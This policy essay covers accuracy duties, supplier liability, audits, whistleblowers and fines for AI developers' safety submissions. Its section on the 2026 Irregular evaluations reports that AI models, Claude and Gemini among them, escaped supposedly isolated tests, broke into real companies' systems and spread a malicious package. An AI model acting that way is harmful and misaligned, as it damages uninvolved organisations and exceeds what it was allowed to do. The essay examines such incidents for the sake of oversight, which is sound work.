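Nuclear law holds the licensee fully responsible and adds a narrower rule for suppliers. The *Deliberate misconduct* rule, section 50.5 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, consultants and their employees. They may not deliberately submit information that they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that is material to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or deliberately cause a licensee to break the rules.

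The ban on false information applies whether the contractor gives it to the NRC, the licensee or another contractor. A testing laboratory therefore can't defend itself by saying it never dealt with the government. AI law needs the same provision because a testing firm may send its results only to the developer that hired it.

According to the NRC, section 50.5 gave people without a licence notice that they too might face enforcement action. But the section requires actual knowledge, which is why the NRC's ban on David Geisen over Davis-Besse failed. A contractor that carelessly sends a licensee the wrong inspection results therefore doesn't breach section 50.5, though the licensee may breach section 50.9.

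### When contract laboratories fabricate data

Drug companies have long paid outside laboratories to run their tests, and some of those laboratories have made up the results. In the 1970s the FDA found serious problems at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois company that tested drugs and pesticides for many manufacturers. A jury convicted three of its former officials of fraud in 1983.

The FDA's 1978 rules on laboratory practice require a company that hires an outside laboratory to tell the laboratory when its work is part of a study that must follow those rules. The requirement is easy to meet, and an AI law could copy it. A supplier that knows a regulator will rely on its work can't later claim that it thought the developer wanted a rough estimate for internal use.

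In 2011 the FDA announced that Cetero Research, which tested drugs for other companies, had falsified records at its Houston laboratory. In about 1,900 instances, the records named technicians who weren't there at the time. The FDA told drug companies that they might have to repeat or recheck about five years of tests, although it did not accuse them of taking part in the falsification.

European regulators have been stricter. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of generic medicines because French inspectors had found manipulated heart recordings at GVK Biosciences, a contract research company in India. The agency had no evidence that the medicines were harmful or ineffective. It exempted about 300 others that had enough supporting data from elsewhere.

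In both cases the regulator could stop relying on the data without first deciding whether the drug companies were to blame. An AI regulator needs this power too, particularly because several developers may use the same testing firm.

Under FDA rules for clinical trials, a drug company can transfer some of its legal duties to a contract research organisation, but only in writing, and it keeps any duty that the document doesn't mention. If the contractor fails in a duty it accepted, it faces the same regulatory action as the drug company would.

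### Does the FRONTIER Act bind suppliers?

The House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would license private assessors, called IVOs. It binds an IVO's subcontractors but not a developer's own suppliers. Under section 5(d), an IVO can hire a specialist for part of an assessment. The specialist must meet every obligation that applies to the IVO for that work, including the ban on knowing misrepresentations and omissions. The IVO remains "fully responsible" for the assessment.

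This combination of full responsibility and direct liability is good, but the bill does little to enforce it against the subcontractor. Section 5 sets fines for developers but none for IVOs or their subcontractors. An IVO that breaks the rules can lose its licence, but a subcontractor may not have one.

The ban on false statements in section 4(e) applies only to "a frontier developer" that knowingly misleads the public. If a testing firm fabricated its results and a developer published them in good faith, neither would breach that section. Section 4(c) mentions a developer's contractors only when describing what an auditor should examine.

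Emergency orders under section 8 would cover more companies. They would bind anyone who has actual notice of an order and works with the developer on the activity it restricts, so a cloud company might have to stop a training run. But these orders are meant to halt dangerous activity and don't require suppliers to provide accurate information.

A supplier that deliberately gave a developer false figures for a confidential federal report could still face prosecution, because federal law punishes a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit an offence, including the false-statements offence in section 1001. These provisions do not cover careless errors by either suppliers or developers.

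### The Irregular tests

Irregular is a Tel Aviv company that tests how well unreleased AI models can hack. It has about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reached the internet during its tests and got into real organisations' systems. Irregular's environment already had an open internet connection, so these models did not have to break out, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

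Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed description. Anthropic's prompt told its model, Claude, that the environment was a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and neither knew. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems.

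In four of those runs, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, it uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it.

Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers believed the target's name was fictional. They normally check such names but missed a little-known website. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Clients typically want results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours.

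The other developers' accounts are similar. OpenAI had also told its models they had no internet access, and it blamed a misconfigured environment. Meta learned of its case from Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May by guessing one password and finding other login details in public online repositories.

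Google said that Gemini had stopped each time before doing further damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said its safety checks had worked as intended and that it therefore did not need to announce the incidents.

### What a report on "isolated" tests would have got wrong

Suppose one of these developers had sent a regulator the following invented passage in June, before anyone noticed the problem:

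> An independent firm tested the model's hacking skills in an isolated environment with no internet access. The model completed [number] of [number] tasks. It took no action outside the environment.

The first sentence misdescribes the method, and the last denies what an official would most want to know. The score in the middle might mislead even if it is counted correctly. In the four runs against the real company that shared the fictional target's name, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target before it looked for the real one. A failed attempt might therefore reflect a broken exercise, and a successful one might have depended on help from the internet.

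Six runs in 141,006 would hardly change an average, but a model breaking into real companies is material even so. The open connection could also have affected other runs, in which the model harmed nobody but looked up an answer.

Under full responsibility, the developer would be in breach from June, even though it didn't know the passage was false. Anthropic has voluntarily taken a similar position, saying it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

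The developer would probably also breach a rule requiring reasonable checks. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

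The developer could answer that the break-ins were rare and came late in very long runs. That would be a good defence for missing them, but it would do little to excuse missing the open connection, which someone could have found in a minute by trying to load a web page.

**Direct supplier liability.** A rule like section 50.5 would not have applied to Irregular in June because, by both companies' accounts, Irregular didn't know the connection was open. If the law covered carelessness, Irregular might also be liable, but carelessness could be difficult to prove because Anthropic wrote the prompt stating that there was no internet access, while Irregular ran the environment that had it.

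The two companies also stress different things about the instructions. Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. Irregular says the instructions in the scenario with the unlucky name included the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Both statements may be true, but an official would need a record of what the companies had agreed.

The best rule for AI is probably full responsibility for the developer, with no penalty if it made reasonable checks, plus direct liability for suppliers that act knowingly or recklessly:

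> A developer is as responsible for a supplied input as for its own material, but owes no penalty if it named the source and made reasonable checks. Anyone who supplies an input knowing that a developer may use it in a submission must not knowingly or recklessly make the input false, misleading or materially incomplete.

This would cover a laboratory like Cetero without threatening a small testing firm over an honest mistake. The developer would still have to correct the submission once it learned of the error.

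### Contract terms that make the duty workable

A developer can make reasonable checks only if its contracts allow them. The most important term gives the developer access to raw logs, which for a hacking test include the transcripts, network traffic and environment settings. Irregular wants testers and developers to agree in advance on how to share transcripts, which makes sense because the transcripts may contain passwords or data from a company the model broke into. The contract should also let the regulator see the logs and require the supplier to keep them for as long as the developer relies on the results.

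Warranties, which are contractual promises that certain facts are true, should cover what the supplier controls. A testing firm can promise that it tested a particular model version, reported every attempt and followed an agreed description of the setup. A promise that the environment "is isolated" is less useful than a promise that "on 4 May we tried to reach the internet from each machine and failed." Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved, because models that can't complete a task often try other approaches.

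A warranty won't usually compensate the developer for a large fine. Under the EU's 3% maximum, a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could owe $600 million, more than seven times the roughly $80 million that Irregular has raised from investors. The warranty is useful mainly because someone at the supplier has to check the facts before signing. Suppliers should get the same promises from their own subcontractors.

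A contractor should notify every client that an error might affect. This worked fairly well in the Irregular case. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about its own on 29 July. According to ETV Bharat, Irregular informed all the affected developers by the end of the month. A contract could require notice within two working days of the first credible sign of a problem, which would leave the developer time to warn the regulator within the five days suggested earlier for corrections.

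The public learned much more slowly. Martin (2026) asked Irregular on 7 August whether other clients had had the same problem, and a spokesperson said the company could not "go into further details" (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*.

Irregular published its own post when only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had come forward. In it, the company said it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", so most readers would have concluded that there was no fourth relevant customer. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the post did not specify how many incidents had occurred. Irregular may have been protecting its clients' confidentiality, which is normally reasonable for a contractor.

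Contracts should therefore say that confidentiality never prevents a supplier from speaking to a regulator or correcting a public description of its own work. They should also include a consent rule modeled on the one in securities law. Before a developer cites an outside test in a submission, the tester should see the passage describing it and either agree to it in writing or attach an objection. Under such a rule, Irregular might have read the words "no internet access" and checked whether they were true.

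## Checking whether a submission is true and complete

A testing firm that reads the passage about its own work can correct mistakes in it, but someone else has to check the rest of the submission. The quickest checks take an official an afternoon, while the most intrusive would put outsiders inside the company for years. Quick checks are better at catching false statements than omissions, because an official can test only the statements the developer made.

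### Comparing documents and reading logs

An official can start by comparing a developer's documents, such as a transparency report with the framework it is supposed to follow, or this quarter's risk summary with last quarter's. This catches contradictions and omissions, such as OpenAI's missing risk tiers, but it would not catch the missing tenth cyberattack test if the developer left it out of every document.

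Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes comparison easier by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. Officials could also compare what a developer told different governments, but they would need permission to share that information. SB 315 lets Illinois pass incident reports to federal officials but does not mention sharing the confidential quarterly summaries.

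An official can use raw logs to check every reported figure, so a break-in that the developer recorded as a pass would be easy to find. But the official can detect omissions only if the set of logs is complete, and a developer that chooses which logs to send can leave out a test's log along with its result. The official should first demand an automatically generated index of all test runs, and then choose which logs to read. The developer has to explain any gap in the index, such as a jump from run 411 to run 413.

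Checking a submission also depends on the developer having kept its test logs. SB 315 requires a developer to keep an unredacted copy of each audit report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, but it doesn't expressly require the developer to keep raw test logs. The House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers and their licensed assessors to keep assessment reports and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. A developer could arguably delete a log that the assessor never saw, because that log doesn't support the report. A better rule would require developers to keep the logs of every test in a covered category, including abandoned tests.

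### Rerunning selected tests

Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into a practice network in four of 50 attempts, and an official reruns the test and gets seven. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about half the time, so the official has learned very little. If the official gets 15 instead, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 100. The gap might still have an innocent explanation, such as a longer time limit in the rerun, so the official needs the exact model version and settings the developer used.

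Rerunning a reported test can expose a false or lucky result, but it won't uncover tests that officials don't know about. Officials should therefore also run some tests of their own. A new cyberattack test, for example, might reveal the same ability as the missing tenth test.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge compliance. The office may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. It would have to request the records of the developer's own tests separately.

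### Four levels of audit

An auditor can combine these checks with staff interviews and internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level and length | Main access | What it can catch | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
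| AAL-2: months | Some model internals; samples of logs; computing records; unredacted safety cases; interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion |
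| AAL-4: continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but those dates seem optimistic because they also called AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and might benefit from more auditing.

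At AAL-1, the auditor would accept the developer's list of nine cyberattack tests largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor reproduces a sample of the developer's tests, and the result depends heavily on how the auditor draws the sample. If a developer lists 60 tests and reports three of them falsely, an auditor who reruns ten at random has a 43% chance of picking at least one of the three. Sampling from the list can't catch tests the developer left off it, so the auditor should draw the sample from the automatic index instead of the submission.

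An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Developers keep internal models, customised versions for particular clients and test builds, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine the safest product and miss a riskier one. Even the audited product may change within days if the developer connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

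### What the audit laws require

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to have independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of independent audit, a compliance audit for large developers and an assessment of the largest developers by an IVO (a licensed private assessor).

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
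|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | A report at least every six months |
| Main question | Did the developer follow the rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Auditor's access | All materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same, expressly unredacted |
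| Government receives | A redacted report | A redacted report, and probably a full copy | The full report, at the same time as the developer |

The Illinois audit is better suited to enforcing an accuracy duty than the federal compliance audit, because its auditor must check compliance with the state's ban on misleading statements, among other rules. The Illinois audit doesn't cover incident reports, because they are in a different section of SB 315.

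The main weakness in Illinois is that state officials may never see an auditor's unredacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to one. The act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters may have expected officials to obtain some anyway. The attorney general might get a report through an investigation, but would need a reason to open the investigation.

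The federal IVO assessment is stronger. The report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording first. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access, and the department can order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. The lead assessor certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, but this can't guarantee that the developer told the IVO everything.

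California has regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Under AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, the state must set up a registry by January 2029, and unregistered auditors may not carry out covered audits after that. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier versions barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they can join the developer once the audit ends.

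A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for IVOs from January 2027. IVOs must have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. State working groups will help identify the safety standards.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a developer can learn about a bad test result before anyone decides whether to report it, while a visiting auditor usually arrives after that decision. Under AAL-3, auditors would work in a similar way to the inside evaluator, reviewing major training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen.

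In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The heads of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord that month. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits. By early December, there was little public evidence that the companies had kept either set of promises. They could provide evidence by publishing the evaluators' names, start dates and terms of access.

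The terms matter because an embedded evaluator sees only what the company lets them see. The evaluator should be able to read the test index without asking, attend release meetings, choose whom to interview and contact the regulator without the company's approval. Even with this access, they may miss problems, as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did.

### A named executive's signature

None of these checks requires anyone at the developer to vouch for the whole submission. American law has required executives of public companies to vouch for their company's reports since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They must also certify that they have set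 up controls to bring material information to their attention and have evaluated whether those controls work. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate under the act's criminal provision can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to 20 if the violation was wilful.

The part about controls would matter more for AI, because a chief executive may truthfully say she never heard of the tenth test, but she would find it much harder to claim that the company had a working system for reporting test results to her if nobody had built one.

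The evidence on certification is mixed. In mid-2002, securities regulators ordered executives of nearly 1,000 large companies to swear to their accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices barely reacted. But *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Beverly Hirtle, 2006) studied 42 banking groups and found that their shares rose on certification, especially for groups that outsiders found hard to understand. AI developers are also hard for outsiders to understand, so the second result is somewhat encouraging. Neither study shows that the accounts became more truthful.

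Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but made more real business decisions to change their results, such as cutting research spending to raise profits. Certification was only one part of the act, so it may not have caused the change. The equivalent risk in AI is that an executive who would have to certify a bad test result decides not to run the test. A certificate should therefore also list any planned tests that the company cancelled, with the reasons.

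Certification won't stop a determined liar, and it may not lead to a conviction. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

### Whistleblowers

The people who ran a test are the most likely to know if a submission omits it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees brought more alleged frauds at large American companies to light than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. More than four in five of these employees whom the study could identify by name said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

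California's SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain colleagues. But lawmakers removed contractors from this protection to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That was a poor concession, because developers rely on outside firms for some of their most important tests and could respond to a contractor's warning by ending the contract.

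In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protection covers employees of a public company's private contractors. An AI law could likewise protect employees of a developer's contractors, and also forbid the developer from punishing the contractor itself. California's AB 1405 provides part of this protection by forbidding registered auditors from retaliating against their own staff for certain disclosures.

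Illinois copied SB 53's focus on safety employees and lets them use an existing state hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine also presents Illinois as going beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates, but the committee's analysis shows that SB 53 has such a process too. The firm says New York's frontier law has no whistleblower provisions.

Money might persuade more people to come forward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000. That may not be enough to justify risking a well-paid career at an AI company, so strong protection against retaliation probably matters more.

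A whistleblower may be wrong or have seen only part of the evidence, so the regulator should use a tip to decide which logs to demand. An employee who can name a test and the week it ran saves officials from searching thousands of runs.

### Who pays the auditor?

Under SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit rules, the developer can choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

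An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared ordinary pollution audits with audits in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

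Measuring smoke is easier than judging a safety case, and there were many more pollution auditors to choose from. Even so, a regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and collect their fees from developers. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditing and industry. California should at least restore the 12-month ban for lead auditors.

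The IVO's legal immunity under the FRONTIER Act would also weaken its incentives. Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The argument for immunity is that few firms would take the work if one catastrophe could bankrupt them. An IVO could still lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended adequate fixes.

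### Scarce experts and shared secrets

There may not be enough qualified auditors. Illinois gave the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Citizen Portal reports that a California Chamber of Commerce representative called AB 1405 premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors.

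The small number of experts also makes independence harder. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the guide to implementing SB 53, one contributor has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves aren't improper, and a ban on hiring anyone with industry ties would exclude many of the people who understand the work.

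Starting with factual checks would help, because comparing a table with an index of test runs takes much less expertise than judging whether a safety case is persuasive. Accountants or ordinary software auditors could do much of this checking, leaving specialists for the harder questions. The FRONTIER Act would also not require assessments until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence, although one firm could hardly serve every company covered.

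The security objection is more serious. An auditor with deep access could leak a model's weights or a method for making a weapon, and every additional person with access is another target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use monitored devices, work on the company's premises and split into separate teams that each see only part of the sensitive material. Software that lets auditors and companies protect their secrets from each other has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

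SB 315 lets developers forbid auditors to take notes or copy documents. Such restrictions are reasonable for model weights and weapons information, but an auditor who can't keep a list of this year's tests can't tell whether any are missing from next year's list. The FRONTIER Act's rule for IVOs is better because it requires the developer's restrictions to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored". A developer that won't let a copy of its test index leave the building could keep a sealed copy there for the next auditor to open.

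## Choosing penalties and enforcers

Once an audit or a whistleblower exposes a missing test, someone has to decide how to penalize the developer. Lawmakers can choose from five main penalties, alone or in combination.

| Penalty | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per violation | SB 53: up to $1 million | Predictable | Trivial for a very large company |
| Daily accrual | FRONTIER Act: up to $1 million per violation per day | Gives the developer a reason to correct quickly | Useless if the breach counts as over on the day of filing |
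| Share of turnover | EU AI Act: up to 3% | Grows with the company | Weak against a rich start-up with few sales |
| Refusal to process, or withdrawal of approval | The FDA's suspension of drug reviews | Costs sales without a fine | Needs an approval process, and may hurt users |
| Personal liability | UK Online Safety Act: up to two years in prison | The company can't serve the sentence | Hard to prove, and may fall on a scapegoat |

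EU merger law has used both fixed and revenue-based caps on fines. Until 2004, a company that misled the European Commission about a merger risked a fine of at most €50,000, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). The maximum then rose to 1% of the company's global revenue.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $60 billion gets a bad test result just before a launch. Hiding the result is worth $50 million to the company, and there is a 20% chance that someone will find out. A company that cared only about money would compare the $50 million with a fifth of the fine. To deter this company, the fine has to exceed $250 million, the gain divided by the chance of detection.

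| Rule | Fine if caught | Expected cost at a 20% chance | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | No |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | $18 million | No |
| 3% of turnover | $1.8 billion | $360 million | Yes |

The $1 million cap would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught. The daily penalty would take 250 days to reach $250 million, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. A bill in Congress would set higher daily penalties, though for a different purpose. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies could owe up to $2 million a day for breaking rules on keeping AI systems stoppable, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At $2 million a day, the developer would still have to stay in breach for more than four months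 before the fine exceeded its gain.

The 20% chance of detection is an assumption, because nobody knows how many false submissions go unnoticed. If the chance were 5%, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. The 3% maximum would still deter this developer unless the chance of detection fell below about 2.8%.

The calculation leaves out several costs that would help deter the developer, such as the customers it might lose and the lawsuits investors might bring. If exposure cost the developer $200 million in lost business and legal bills, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough. But reputation may be a weak deterrent here. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost far more through damaged reputations than through legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found no comparable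 loss when companies broke environmental rules. Customers and investors punish a company that cheats them, but they seem to care less when the victims are strangers, as most of the people at risk from a hidden cyberattack test would be.

Two other omissions make the fine look more effective than it is. A company may pay years after it makes its gain, and a fine five years away deters less than one due next month. More importantly, the table assumes the regulator imposes the maximum fine.

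### What EU regulators charged for misleading them

Merger control is a good test of that assumption. Companies planning a large merger in the EU must notify the European Commission and supply correct information. The Commission can fine them for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect information, even if the merger itself is harmless.

Facebook was the first company fined under the 2004 rules. When it notified the European Commission of its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it said it couldn't reliably match the two services' users automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), the matching had already been possible in 2014 and Facebook staff knew it. The Commission called the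 breach "at least negligent". Facebook said the errors were unintentional, according to Fortune (2017), which put the maximum fine at $276 million.

In January 2017 General Electric (GE) asked the European Commission for approval to buy LM, a maker of turbine blades, and said it was not developing any offshore wind turbine more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. In fact it was already marketing a 12-megawatt one to customers. *Case M.8436* (2019) found GE negligent and fined it €52 million. The Commission accepted that the false information had not changed the outcome of its review, but it didn't consider the breach any less serious for that reason. It also rejected GE's reliance on its lawyers as grounds for reducing the fine.

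The Sigma-Aldrich case involved the clearest deceit. In 2015 the company, which makes laboratory chemicals, had to sell part of its business so that the German group Merck could buy the rest. It did not tell the Commission about iCap, a "smart" bottle cap it was developing for the products it had to sell. *Just How Honest Does One Have to be with the Commission?* (Vande Walle, 2022) describes how Sigma-Aldrich put iCap in a separate category, "packaging R&D", and then answered the Commission's questions as if they covered only "product R&D". When the Commission asked about research agreements with other companies, Sigma-Aldrich replied that it had no formal ones for its "current" products, which left out iCap because it was not yet on sale. The Commission found that Sigma-Aldrich acted intentionally and fined it €7.5 million.

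In October 2026 the Commission fined Kingspan, an Irish maker of building materials, €40 million over a merger it had abandoned in 2022. According to The Irish Times' *Kingspan faces €40m fine for misleading EU regulators over abandoned deal* (2026), the Commission said Kingspan had denied the existence of key documents and claimed it couldn't provide information that only it had. Kingspan plans to appeal.

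Applying the same rates to the AI developer shows whether these fines would have deterred it. The Sigma-Aldrich and Kingspan percentages are rough because they are based on 2014 and 2024 sales rather than the turnover the Commission used.

| Company | Finding on fault | Fine | Share of turnover | Same share of $60 billion | Expected cost at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | At least negligent | €110 million | 0.44% | $264 million | $53 million |
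| GE, 2019 | Negligent | €52 million | 0.05% | $30 million | $6 million |
| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | Intentional | €7.5 million | About 0.3% | $180 million | $36 million |
| Kingspan, 2026 | At least negligent | €40 million | About 0.47% | $282 million | $56 million |

Fines at Facebook's and Kingspan's rates would only just have outweighed a $50 million gain, and fines at the other two companies' rates would not have. The one company the Commission found to have lied on purpose paid a smaller share of its turnover than two companies whose breaches it called "at least negligent". Vande Walle notes that the decision doesn't explain why Sigma-Aldrich's fine was so much lower than Facebook's and GE's. The company's smaller size probably explains the low amount in euros, but not the low percentage.

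GE's rate is easier to understand. GE argued that the fine should reflect the value of the deal and the small share of its turnover that came from the relevant business, and the Commission took this into account. Google could make the same argument about turnover, but a company that sells only AI could not.

The AI Act's maximum fine is three times that of the merger rules. If the Commission imposed the same fraction of the maximum as it did on GE, the developer in the example would owe about $90 million, with an expected cost of $18 million. At Facebook's fraction, it would owe nearly $800 million, with an expected cost of about $160 million. A 3% ceiling therefore allows fines large enough to deter, but doesn't guarantee them. An AI regulator should publish a starting point for fines for deliberate concealment, such as five times the estimated gain, and lower it only for stated reasons.

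The merger cases also suggest that a 20% chance of detection may be too high an estimate for AI. Nine days after the notification, one of GE's customers wrote to the Commission and described what GE had told it about GE's plans. The Commission admitted that it probably wouldn't have discovered GE's turbine without the letter. Honeywell, which bought the business that Sigma-Aldrich had to sell, complained when it learned that iCap was missing. Customers and buyers had commercial reasons to speak up, but a developer's internal safety test has no customers.

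### How to count violations

The maximum penalty also depends on what counts as one violation. If a developer repeats the same false claim in its transparency report and two quarterly summaries, it may have committed one violation or three. SB 53 sets a maximum "per violation" without specifying how to count repeated claims.

The Commission has not counted infringements consistently. It found that Facebook had committed two infringements by making the same claim in two documents. It divided Kingspan's infringements by subject, with a €10 million fine for each of four subjects, although some of the false information was in the merger notification and some in later replies. Sigma-Aldrich committed three infringements by hiding one project in three documents, and the Commission imposed a single fine for all of them. According to Steptoe, the 1% maximum applies to each infringement, so counting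 more infringements raises the maximum total fine as well as the likely fine.

Under American consumer law, a small penalty can become a large one when courts multiply it by the number of violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The courts counted violations by the number of misleading communications the company circulated, such as brochures. That method would work very badly for a confidential safety report. If a developer sends one false summary to one office, a court might find one violation and impose a penalty of $2,500.

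Daily penalties raise a further problem, because a court has to decide whether a false statement continues. In GE's case the Commission treated the breach as "instantaneous", complete on the day GE filed its notification, so its duration didn't matter. An American court wouldn't have to follow that reasoning, but a developer facing 90 daily penalties under the FRONTIER Act would make the same argument. The statute should prevent it:

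> Each material misstatement or omission in a submission is one violation. The violation continues until the developer corrects the submission, but days count only from when the developer knew, or should have known, that it was wrong.

The last clause protects a developer that discovers an honest error late. Without it, a developer that found a year-old mistake would have to admit to a violation that had already lasted 365 days, and many would rather not report it.

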